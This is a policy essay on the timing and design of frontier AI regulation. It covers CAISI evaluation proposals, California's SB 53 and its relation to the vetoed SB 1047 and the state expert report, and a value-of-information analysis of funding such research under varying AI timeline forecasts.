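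Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its current one. She expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. Recruiting from those companies is almost unavoidable, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest. She also questions OpenAI's plan for CAISI to certify private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves. This might be quicker to set up and would avoid assessors whose clients are the companies they judge.

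OpenAI's deadline rule addresses a real problem: without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up useful products for months, and no official would have to justify the delay. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. This would protect better against a catastrophe but depend just as much on good evaluators. If evaluators are slow, developers will press for exemptions, as European companies pressed for a later start to the AI Act.

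Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. The law could also treat releases differently depending on whether the developer can undo them, letting a model that runs on the company's own servers go ahead but making a downloadable model wait.

OpenAI wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that Congress can cancel those laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests, so for a time there might be neither state laws nor reliable tests. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI met a performance standard, such as evaluating every qualifying model on time for a full year.

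## How findings reach lawmakers

A finding about when or how to regulate AI affects regulation only when someone with the power to adopt a rule uses it. That official has to need the answer, trust the people who supply it, have the legal power and staff to act on it, and have a political opportunity to do so. Many findings go unused because at least one of these conditions is missing.

Officials can pass over research from the start because they are asking about something else. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered superintelligence and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. Nick Bostrom's book on catastrophic risk had come out four years earlier, but the committee wanted advice on bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies.

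Lawmakers' trust in a finding depends on who brings it as well as on how good it is. A shortage of staff or money can be a more ordinary obstacle. California's justice department estimated that one version of SB 53 would require eight new staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators it couldn't absorb the cost, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

The political opening is the hardest condition to plan for. The same Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global AI summit by the end of 2019. The government held one in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the risks of AI a public concern. Openings can also close. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, even though Britain had willing ministers, respected experts and a government institute that tested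 models.

### A veto and a request for evidence

In California, all four conditions were met within a year of the failure of a bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors, to be able to shut their models down, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then amended it in response to industry advice, and it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

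Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked evidence.

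Newsom announced at the same time that he was working on the analysis he wanted with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, and others, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Li had criticized the bill. Opponents of the bill could therefore hardly dismiss her as a supporter, but the governor was also taking advice from someone who shared some of his doubts.

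Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung of GovAI reviewed the draft, which shows one way a small institute can reach a governor without a direct connection.

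Bommasani and colleagues did not forecast AI's future in the report, but noted that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. They took their account of AI's abilities largely from the first *International AI Safety Report* and added evidence that had appeared since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI expected its models to be able to help novices create known biological threats soon.

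The group also drew on history, including the secrecy of tobacco and oil companies and early internet design decisions that lasted long after their risks were clear. From this it concluded that California should find out more about AI companies, check what they say and keep its rules easy to update. Newsom had asked for a trajectory, but the group gave him reasons to act without one, since its advice is sound whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty.

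### The recommendations and the law

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. The table compares the new law with that bill and with the group's advice.

| Subject | The group's advice | SB 53 as signed | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Have developers publish risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model | Published safety plans, plus a duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm |
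| Outside assessment | Encourage independent evaluation and legally protect the researchers who do it | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Mandatory outside audits |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and risks that break no law | Covers employees who work on critical safety risks, including when they report dangers that break no law | Protected employees who reported violations |
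| Incidents | Require reports from developers and invite them from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Developers report within 72 hours |
| Which developers to cover | Don't use compute alone; be able to change the measure as well as the number | A compute threshold, with a revenue test for the heavier duties; a state department recommends changes each year | Compute and cost thresholds, which a state board could partly update |
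| Effects after release | Publish information on how widely people use models, and for what | No such duty | No such duty |

SB 53 differs most from the group's recommendations on outside assessment. The group summarized its approach as "trust but verify" and warned that disclosure is often not enough to hold companies accountable. SB 53 requires much disclosure but little verification. It also lacks the legal protection the group wanted for independent researchers, whom companies can ban from their services for exposing flaws.

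The revenue test also fits poorly with the group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. SB 53 avoids one problem they identified, because a large company that only experiments with AI won't reach the compute threshold. But a developer that reaches the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It must report incidents, but when it releases a model it has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

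Some of these gaps appeared very late. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual audits from 2030, specifically to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September the legislature removed them. That month's analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists this among a series of changes made "to address opposition concerns":

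- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Risk assessments of models that companies use internally became confidential.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers.

One change made the law broader by counting an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, instead of more than 100.

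Public arguments about SB 53 lagged behind its amendments. On September 12, the day the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, a document from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still included the sponsors' praise for the attorney general's power to update the law, which amendments had removed a week earlier. It also included an industry group's attack on a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. A researcher's comments on the July draft would have been out of date. Anyone who wants a recommendation to stay in a bill needs to be available in the final week, when legislators decide what to give up.

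### What the report changed

Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, and most of SB 53's main duties were already in SB 1047, so the report can't have given him the idea of published safety plans or whistleblower protections.

The order of events still suggests that the report had some influence. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, three weeks before the final report came out. The bill then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on transparency and incidents in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light".

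On July 1, a week before Wiener's amendments, the US Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which could have made the new duties unenforceable. Wiener may have been waiting for the report, the Senate vote, or both.

The wording of the July draft is better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to consider how early a developer can tell whether a threshold covers it, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Under the draft, the attorney general would have to weigh the same three factors when updating the law. The sponsors also credited the report for the combination of mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by the public.

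The legislature cites the report in the law's findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations". Wiener and Newsom both had reasons to emphasize the law's connection to the report. Wiener needed the governor's signature, and Newsom needed a reason to sign a second bill by the same author on the same subject. The group had declined to argue for or against any bill.

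The report probably changed what the governor would sign more than what legislators wanted. It may also have made stronger rules harder to pass, because a legislator who still wanted to ban unreasonably risky releases could no longer cite the state's own experts. But the veto alone might have led Wiener to write a narrower bill, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 weakened the claim that frontier developers couldn't operate under it. Separating these causes would require studying the drafts closely and interviewing the people who wrote them.

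Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to base a federal law on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's plan includes annual independent audits, which California had dropped nine months earlier. A recommendation that one legislature drops can therefore return in another, sometimes with a company's support.

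### A federal rule that disappeared

The federal government had a simpler plan for learning what frontier developers were doing, but never put it into effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their large training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests.

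The proposal met most of the conditions for success. Officials wanted the information, and Winter and Bullock found that the few companies affected did not object to the basic idea. The department also had a legal basis in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. But the department took more than ten months to publish a draft, and had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

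The rule failed because the people who wanted it left office before finishing it, not because anyone had shown that the reports would be useless or too expensive. A completed rule would probably have lasted longer, since an agency can't normally repeal one quickly. Researchers who advise an agency late in a president's term should therefore ask how much of the work can be finished before the next inauguration, because a simpler rule that is ready in six months may be more useful than a better one that takes fifteen.

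California's SB 53 kept parts of the idea. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. This is only a partial replacement, because a state emergency office doesn't have the federal government's classified intelligence or its weapons experts, who could judge whether a test result is alarming.

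SB 53 is also harder to undo than an executive order because a new governor can't revoke it alone. A court could still strike it down, and Congress could override it.

### Federal law and political money

Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI safety in late 2026, when Amodei published his outline for one. Federal testing of new models also remained voluntary.

Attempts to override state AI laws have continued since the Senate rejected the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order that LawAI had analyzed in draft. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a lasting override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

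OpenAI proposes what it calls *reverse federalism*, in which states try out rules, Congress adopts the ones they agree on, and the federal law then replaces the state rules. Companies would follow one set of rules, and OpenAI would no longer have to deal with stricter states. SB 53 has a less drastic way to avoid duplication: it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of parts of the state law, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

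Winter and Bullock argued in April 2026 that transparency laws were passing while far more sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, had no realistic chance in the near future. Since then, AI companies have begun to publicly discuss slowing down, which few people expected in April. But no US legislature has responded with a binding limit on development, so their description of what can pass still looks right.

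Companies and their critics both spend heavily on these questions. Most of the large sums go to elections. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, about seven times its total for the year before. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. (These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.)

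Coefficient Giving committed more money than Leading the Future raised that year, but the two groups' money is used for different purposes. American charities can fund research and some lobbying, but they cannot campaign for or against a candidate. Legislators who read an institute's paper on audits may also be wondering who will fund advertisements against them.

Money hasn't decided every vote. SB 53 passed despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several other business groups, and only one senator voted to keep the federal moratorium. The business groups may have had more effect on the details of SB 53, since the September amendments met several of their objections. The public record doesn't show which of those amendments legislators would have accepted without lobbying.

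### Experiments on whether officials use evidence

One case can't show how often research changes policy. Economists have tested the question directly, mostly with local governments and simple measures.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, they offered officials the results of studies of public programs. Mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average didn't care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

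In the second experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, they asked municipalities whether they were sending such letters. Informing a mayor had made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

The experiment is strong evidence that ignorance can be the obstacle, because the mayors who received the information were chosen at random. It doesn't show whether the letters worked as well in these towns as in the original studies. The mayors also had good reason to like the policy, which costs little and brings in revenue.

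US cities that ran their own trials often didn't use the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 cities. The cities had worked with behavioral scientists to test changes to their messages to residents, such as a reworded letter. They later adopted the tested changes in 27 percent of cases.

The best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether the trial had altered a message the city was already sending. The strength of the results predicted little. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes to existing messages, compared with 12 percent when the trial had introduced a new message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to inertia. If a city already mails a bill every month, the improved wording stays in the template, but someone has to pay for a new letter and remember to send it.

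Trials weren't randomly assigned to use existing messages, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. The cities had also volunteered to run experiments, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most. If so, 27 percent may be high for cities in general.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly assigned US congressional offices to a program that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices came to value research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. Most bills never become law, though, and a bill that cites research isn't necessarily a better one.

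### Why AI rules are a harder case

A mayor can send reminder letters without asking anyone's permission and see within months whether people pay. SB 53 had to pass several committees, both chambers and a governor, while business groups argued against it. If the law works, it will prevent accidents, but nobody can count the accidents it prevented. For these reasons, telling legislators about a study of AI rules probably changes policy less often than telling Brazilian mayors about a study of reminder letters.

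Some differences could instead increase the demand for evidence on AI. Legislators pay more attention to a prominent bill than a city does to the wording of a parking notice, and both sides of a contested question look for research they can use. But people who already know what they want will choose the studies that suit them, and the experiments with mayors and cities provide little evidence about that kind of use.

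The experiments also test a different obstacle from the one California faced. Some Brazilian mayors hadn't known that the letters worked. Newsom already accepted that frontier AI could be dangerous when he vetoed SB 1047, so another briefing on the danger would probably not have changed his decision. He needed rules he could defend to the technology industry, from people the industry would find hard to dismiss. An institute that measures its reach by counting the officials it has briefed could overlook that need.

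The finding about inertia may carry over better. Several AI companies already published safety policies and reports on new models before SB 53 required them. A developer can meet the law's reporting duty with the document it already publishes alongside a model, much as a city can improve a billing notice it already sends. The audits would have needed a new industry of auditors, and legislators dropped them. That fits the pattern in the cities, but the audits also had determined opponents, and one law isn't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

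## Is the research worth funding when the arrival date is unknown?

A funder who funds a study of AI rules does so because it might help some government make a better decision. Economists call the expected improvement the *value of information*. Three things reduce that value: the study may not find the answer, officials may ignore it, and transformative AI may arrive first.

### What an answer would be worth

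Suppose again that a new kind of AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, that a dangerous system causes a loss of 200, and that a permanent rule preventing all of it costs 20. Without research, a government should adopt the rule, because the expected loss without it is 40. A government that knew whether the system was dangerous would adopt the rule only if it was, at an average cost of 4 (20 percent of 20). Knowing is therefore worth 16, the difference between 20 and 4.

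Learning whether AI is dangerous is worth most to a government that is close to undecided about regulating it. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the rule costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent, and knowing the truth is worth 18. That knowledge is worth 10 if the chance is 50 percent, and less than 2 if it is 1 percent. People who are already nearly certain that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, should expect little benefit from research on the question.

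Real studies are sometimes wrong. The table shows what a study is worth if the chance of danger is 20 percent and the study is equally reliable for dangerous and safe systems.

| How often the study is right | Value to the government |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10.8 |
| 100% | 16 |

A study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because the government would regulate whatever the result. The rule is worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent, and a reassuring result would lower that chance only to 14 percent.

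Research on how to regulate can be valuable even if nobody learns more about the danger beforehand. In the two-period example, the ability to repeal an early rule cut its expected cost from 20 to 12. Legal research that produced a dependable way to repeal the rule would therefore be worth 8 to a government that was going to regulate early, which is half the value of perfect knowledge.

These figures assume that the project succeeds and the government acts on the result. If a project has a 5 percent chance of settling whether the system is dangerous, and the government has a 10 percent chance of acting on the answer, the project is worth 0.5 percent of 16, or 0.08. If each unit is $1 billion, that is $80 million. Coefficient Giving's usual first grant was at most $4 million. Losses in the billions of dollars are plausible. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million,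 so the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in Righetti's epidemic scenario would amount to a loss of over $120 billion.

However, the 5 and 10 percent figures are invented, and almost any project looks worthwhile when a funder multiplies a small made-up probability by a very large loss. The calculation is more useful for comparing two projects, because the size of the loss affects both.

### The discount for arriving late

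*Broad Timelines*, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published with Forethought in March 2026, gives some of the odds a funder would need. It reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of this happening at 28 percent during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later.

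If research is worthless once transformative AI exists, work that pays off by the end of the current term keeps 72 percent of its value, and work that pays off by the end of the next term keeps 37 percent. Ord's own forecast implies a much smaller loss. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 percent of its value. Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, so by his estimate the same project would keep only about half.

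| Work pays off by | Value kept, Kokotajlo's forecast | Value kept, Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | About 90% |
| January 2033 | 37% | About 70% |
| January 2037 | 24% | About 55% |

(Ord's figures for 2033 and 2037 are interpolated between his one in five chance and his median date, 2038.)

The two forecasts differ partly because the two men are forecasting different things. Ord is forecasting AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Such AI could arrive some years after AI that matches top experts.

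Researchers often have to choose between finishing sooner and having a better chance of being right. On Kokotajlo's figures, a study that is right 80 percent of the time and yields its benefits by January 2029 is worth the same as one that is right 90 percent of the time and yields them four years later (5.6 × 0.72 and 10.8 × 0.37 both come to 4.0). On Ord's figures, the slower study is worth about 50 percent more.

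Research becomes useful when a rule takes effect, so a funder has to add lawmaking time to research time. California took a year from Newsom's request for evidence to his signature on SB 53, with only three months of that after the final report. The federal reporting rule was still unfinished 15 months after President Biden ordered it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for listed high-risk uses will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A two-year study that begins in January 2027 would become useful in spring 2029 if a legislature then moved as fast as California's did after the report. On Kokotajlo's figures, it would keep about 70 percent of its value. At the EU's pace, it would become useful in late 2035 and keep about 28 percent.

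An all-or-nothing discount undervalues research that remains useful after the date. If research that misses the date keeps half its value, a payoff in January 2033 keeps about 68 percent of its value on Kokotajlo's figures, instead of 37 percent. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, would probably put the remaining value higher. But the discount overvalues a law that takes effect a month before the date, because the agency enforcing it would have had no time to hire anyone.

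### Forecasts that change faster than grants

Kokotajlo's spring figures are already out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter by August.

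Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the spring, Kokotajlo had given only a 27 percent chance of a nearly identical milestone by the end of 2028, a deadline one year later.

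Under the new forecast, a project that started today and led to a law in a year, as California's did, would keep between 35 and 65 percent of its value. Projects that take several years look much worse than they did in March.

A funder shouldn't simply adopt the November figures, though. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was plausible. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speedup the group now infers. The model was clearly wrong somewhere, and Lifland and colleagues have not yet worked out where. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, whereas the group thinks it likely. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected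 outcome, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

Recent experience favors leaning toward the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are better evidence about the next two years than about the 2030s.

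The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A pacing law would delay the arrival date and give slower research more time to produce results. A funder who expects governments to slow development should therefore discount long projects less. Research that helps bring about a slowdown also gives other projects more time, a benefit that the simple calculation leaves out.

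Since forecasts can change this much within a quarter, a funder could pay for a long project in stages and stop if the project no longer has a reasonable chance of finishing in time. But stages that are too short would damage the project, because an institute can't easily hire a good lawyer with only six months of guaranteed funding.

### Dividing money between quick and slow work

Ord concludes that nobody should plan around a single date. Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with very short timelines, gave an 80 percent range that ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord warns governments against picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, because that probably won't happen until the events are under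 way, when only crude responses remain.

He wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI arriving early, when society is least ready. He thinks people who already work on AI risk prepare for this a lot, and may even be betting on an early date. If AI arrives in 2035 instead, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made voters far more willing to regulate. Research tailored to today's companies and Congress would lose much of its value, while new research fields, institutions and trained officials would have had time to mature.

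Slow projects therefore have to be better than quick ones to win funding, but perhaps not by much. On Kokotajlo's spring figures, a project that pays off by January 2033 must be about twice as valuable as one that pays off by January 2029 (72 divided by 37). On Ord's figures, it must be only about 30 percent more valuable. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

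Ord took a different approach in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought that work done long before a danger arrives often targets the wrong problem, which he called *nearsightedness*, and that specific research done then could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But early work that trains people, attracts others or corrects a field's direction has more time to produce results, as does work that has to happen in a fixed order. He recommended about a decade of mostly general preparation, followed by more work on specific risks.

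The difficulty of foreseeing how AI will develop is a weaker reason to delay research on AI rules than it was in 2014. Someone drafting an AI law then couldn't have known about large language models, while someone drafting one now can test the proposal against several years of incidents and existing laws. Some of the work also has to be done in a fixed order. Researchers have to develop a reliable test before an agency can require it, and European regulators have already had to wait for missing standards.

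Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on the choice. He compared safety work useful if human-level AI came within 20 years with work useful if it came in the following 50. He assumed that nobody knew how hard the problem was, so that each doubling of effort would add about the same chance of solving it. An extra dollar is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the resources. In his first model:

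value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = ratio of the two probabilities × ratio of how relevant today's work would be × (total effort if AI comes late ÷ total effort if it comes early)

Median guesses from a few colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these made extra work for early AI about three times as valuable as extra work for late AI. In his second model, he counted only the further work that today's work would attract. He multiplied the 0.22 by 3, the ratio of past effort on late AI to past effort on early AI, which made work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI.

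The models were more useful for showing what mattered than for settling the question. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and about 150 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If early and late AI are now equally likely and the other guesses stand, early work comes out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 in the first and 3 to 1 in the second. But if researchers have done twice as much work for early AI as for late AI, late work comes out ahead in the second model by 2 to 1.

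If some work helps only when AI arrives by January 2029 and other work helps only when it comes later, the same assumption about diminishing returns implies that the field as a whole should split its money in proportion to the odds, 28 to 72 on Kokotajlo's spring figures. If extra effort does twice as much good in the early case, the early share rises to 44 percent. A single funder also has to consider what others are doing. If other funders have put $8 million of their $10 million into early work, a newcomer with $10 million should put everything into late work, because early work already has more than 28 percent of the combined $20 million. The field can therefore be balanced even if many of its institutes each plan for one period, as Ord and Cotton-Barratt both suggest.

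Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good people's work and money can do if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans based on existing methods are most useful in the earliest case. Outreach to students, support for junior politicians and links with Chinese safety researchers take longer to have an effect. Experienced researchers and policymakers can do the most to prevent an AI takeover if automation comes soon, because they can start immediately. Funders may do more good if it comes around 2035, because new organizations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two.

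Forethought also estimates that, provided people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent better if AI research became fully automated around 2035 instead of by 2027. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The estimate is harder to accept than the point about hiring because it depends on contestable judgments about what makes a future good, including how much harm comes from concentrated power and from authoritarian states.

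The portfolio of research on AI rules would include quick projects, such as studies of existing legal powers, draft bills and emergency plans, and slower ones, such as verification technology, new testing methods and training for future regulators. Some projects belong in both groups, because a team that drafts a bill quickly this year may still be working together in 2035.

### Tractability

*Tractability* is the progress expected from an extra unit of money or work. It varies greatly among questions about AI regulation, and the most valuable answers are often the hardest to get. Suppose a team has a 1 percent chance of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which would be worth 16 units, and a 20 percent chance of working out how to make a rule repealable, which would be worth 8. The expected value of the work on repeal is then 1.6 units, ten times the 0.16 expected from the work on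 danger.

Researchers have a good record of answering narrow questions, such as which legal powers an agency already has or how many models a compute threshold would cover. California's expert group finished its report in less than nine months.

Research has made much less progress on broad questions. Decades of forecasting have not narrowed the range of predicted arrival dates, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is or how quickly tests reveal harm. More funding would not necessarily make those two measurements possible, because AI companies hold most of the data.

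Past successes also show only what earlier grants achieved, and the next grant may achieve less. Many people want to do this work, but experienced supervisors and grantmakers seem much scarcer. Until there are more of them, a funder may get better results by training research leads than by paying for another ten papers.

### Neglectedness

Funding research on a tractable problem may still be a poor use of money if others will solve it anyway. Nobody seems to have counted the people who study the timing and design of AI rules, or how much funders spend on that research. The available totals mix governance with security, training and other work. Ord says AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which favors doing direct work now, but he gives no figures.

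The gaps in the research are better evidence of whether more funding would help. Few researchers have used robust decision making to study AI rules, or worked on ways for rival countries to verify how each other's data centers are being used. Think tanks, companies, trade associations and the staff of several legislatures already study transparency laws and federal preemption, so another general paper on either would probably add little.

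These gaps may exist partly because the questions are hard to study. Nobody has a tested model of how much harm AI rules prevent, and much work on verification requires technical skills that most policy institutes lack. A funder who finds an unstudied question should therefore check whether anyone has already tried to study it.

A problem can also stop being neglected quickly. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, tripling the resources for a problem cuts the value of the next dollar by two thirds. Coefficient Giving's spending is roughly tripling this year. If research on AI rules receives a proportional share, the case for another grant is much weaker than it was in 2024. But the new money can't immediately produce more experienced researchers, so good projects may remain scarce for some time.

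### Objections to paying for it

Politics may influence regulation far more than knowledge does, as seems to have happened when California dropped audits from SB 53. If the chance that a government acts on an answer is 1 percent instead of 10, the project valued at $80 million above is worth $8 million. If it also doesn't pay off until January 2033, it is worth about $3 million using Kokotajlo's spring figures, which is less than a large grant.

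This is a strong objection to studies that no official has asked for. It is weaker against work on a decision that a government is about to make, as in California, where the governor had asked for evidence. A project's value depends on the chance of finding an answer multiplied by the chance that officials act on it, so doubling either chance adds the same value. A funder might therefore get more from paying a researcher to stay available while legislators amend a bill than from paying for a second study.

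Results may also come too late, particularly if the November forecasts are right, but research done in advance can shorten the lawmaking that follows. US courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) infers that an agency has to do considerable research before it formally proposes a rule and takes comments. An agency that can draw on existing studies can propose a rule sooner.

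Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period for rules on military or foreign affairs, or in an emergency, and some AI rules may qualify. Officials writing an emergency rule would have little time to commission research, so they would have to rely on existing research.

A well-intended rule can also do harm. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites one study in which policies meant to make AI easier to explain could leave both consumers and companies worse off, and another in which requiring full transparency about algorithms could hurt their users. These studies show that a disclosure rule can do harm its supporters didn't expect, though they concern explanations of how products work and don't show that reporting safety tests to an agency would have the same effect. Legislators know about these harms only because researchers looked for them.

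Poor research can also make a government's decisions worse. In the example, a study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing to a government that knows how unreliable it is. If the government trusts the study completely, its expected cost rises from 20 to 24.8, because it sometimes abandons the rule when the system is dangerous. Institutes that exaggerate their confidence to get officials' attention can therefore do more damage than ones that officials ignore.

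Some critics fear that rules on frontier AI would slow economic growth. Ritchie and colleagues reply that most of the gains will probably come from using AI rather than developing it, and that users may capture most of the value. Governments that want growth should therefore concentrate on helping people adopt AI. This reply is convincing for a reporting rule that affects a handful of developers, but less convincing for a rule that delays better models, because users would have to wait for them too.

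Funders may shape what researchers conclude. Institutes that depend on Coefficient Giving, which prioritizes catastrophic risk, have a reason to find such risks important. AI companies and free-market donors have their own interests. Nobody seems to have measured how much funders' interests change the conclusions of research on AI rules, but funders can bias a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if nobody falsifies a result.

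Bias also reduces the value of information. A government learns nothing from an institute that was always going to support its default policy, whether that policy is to regulate or to wait. Funders could reduce the problem by paying teams with opposing views to analyze the same rule. Legislators would also find such studies harder to dismiss.

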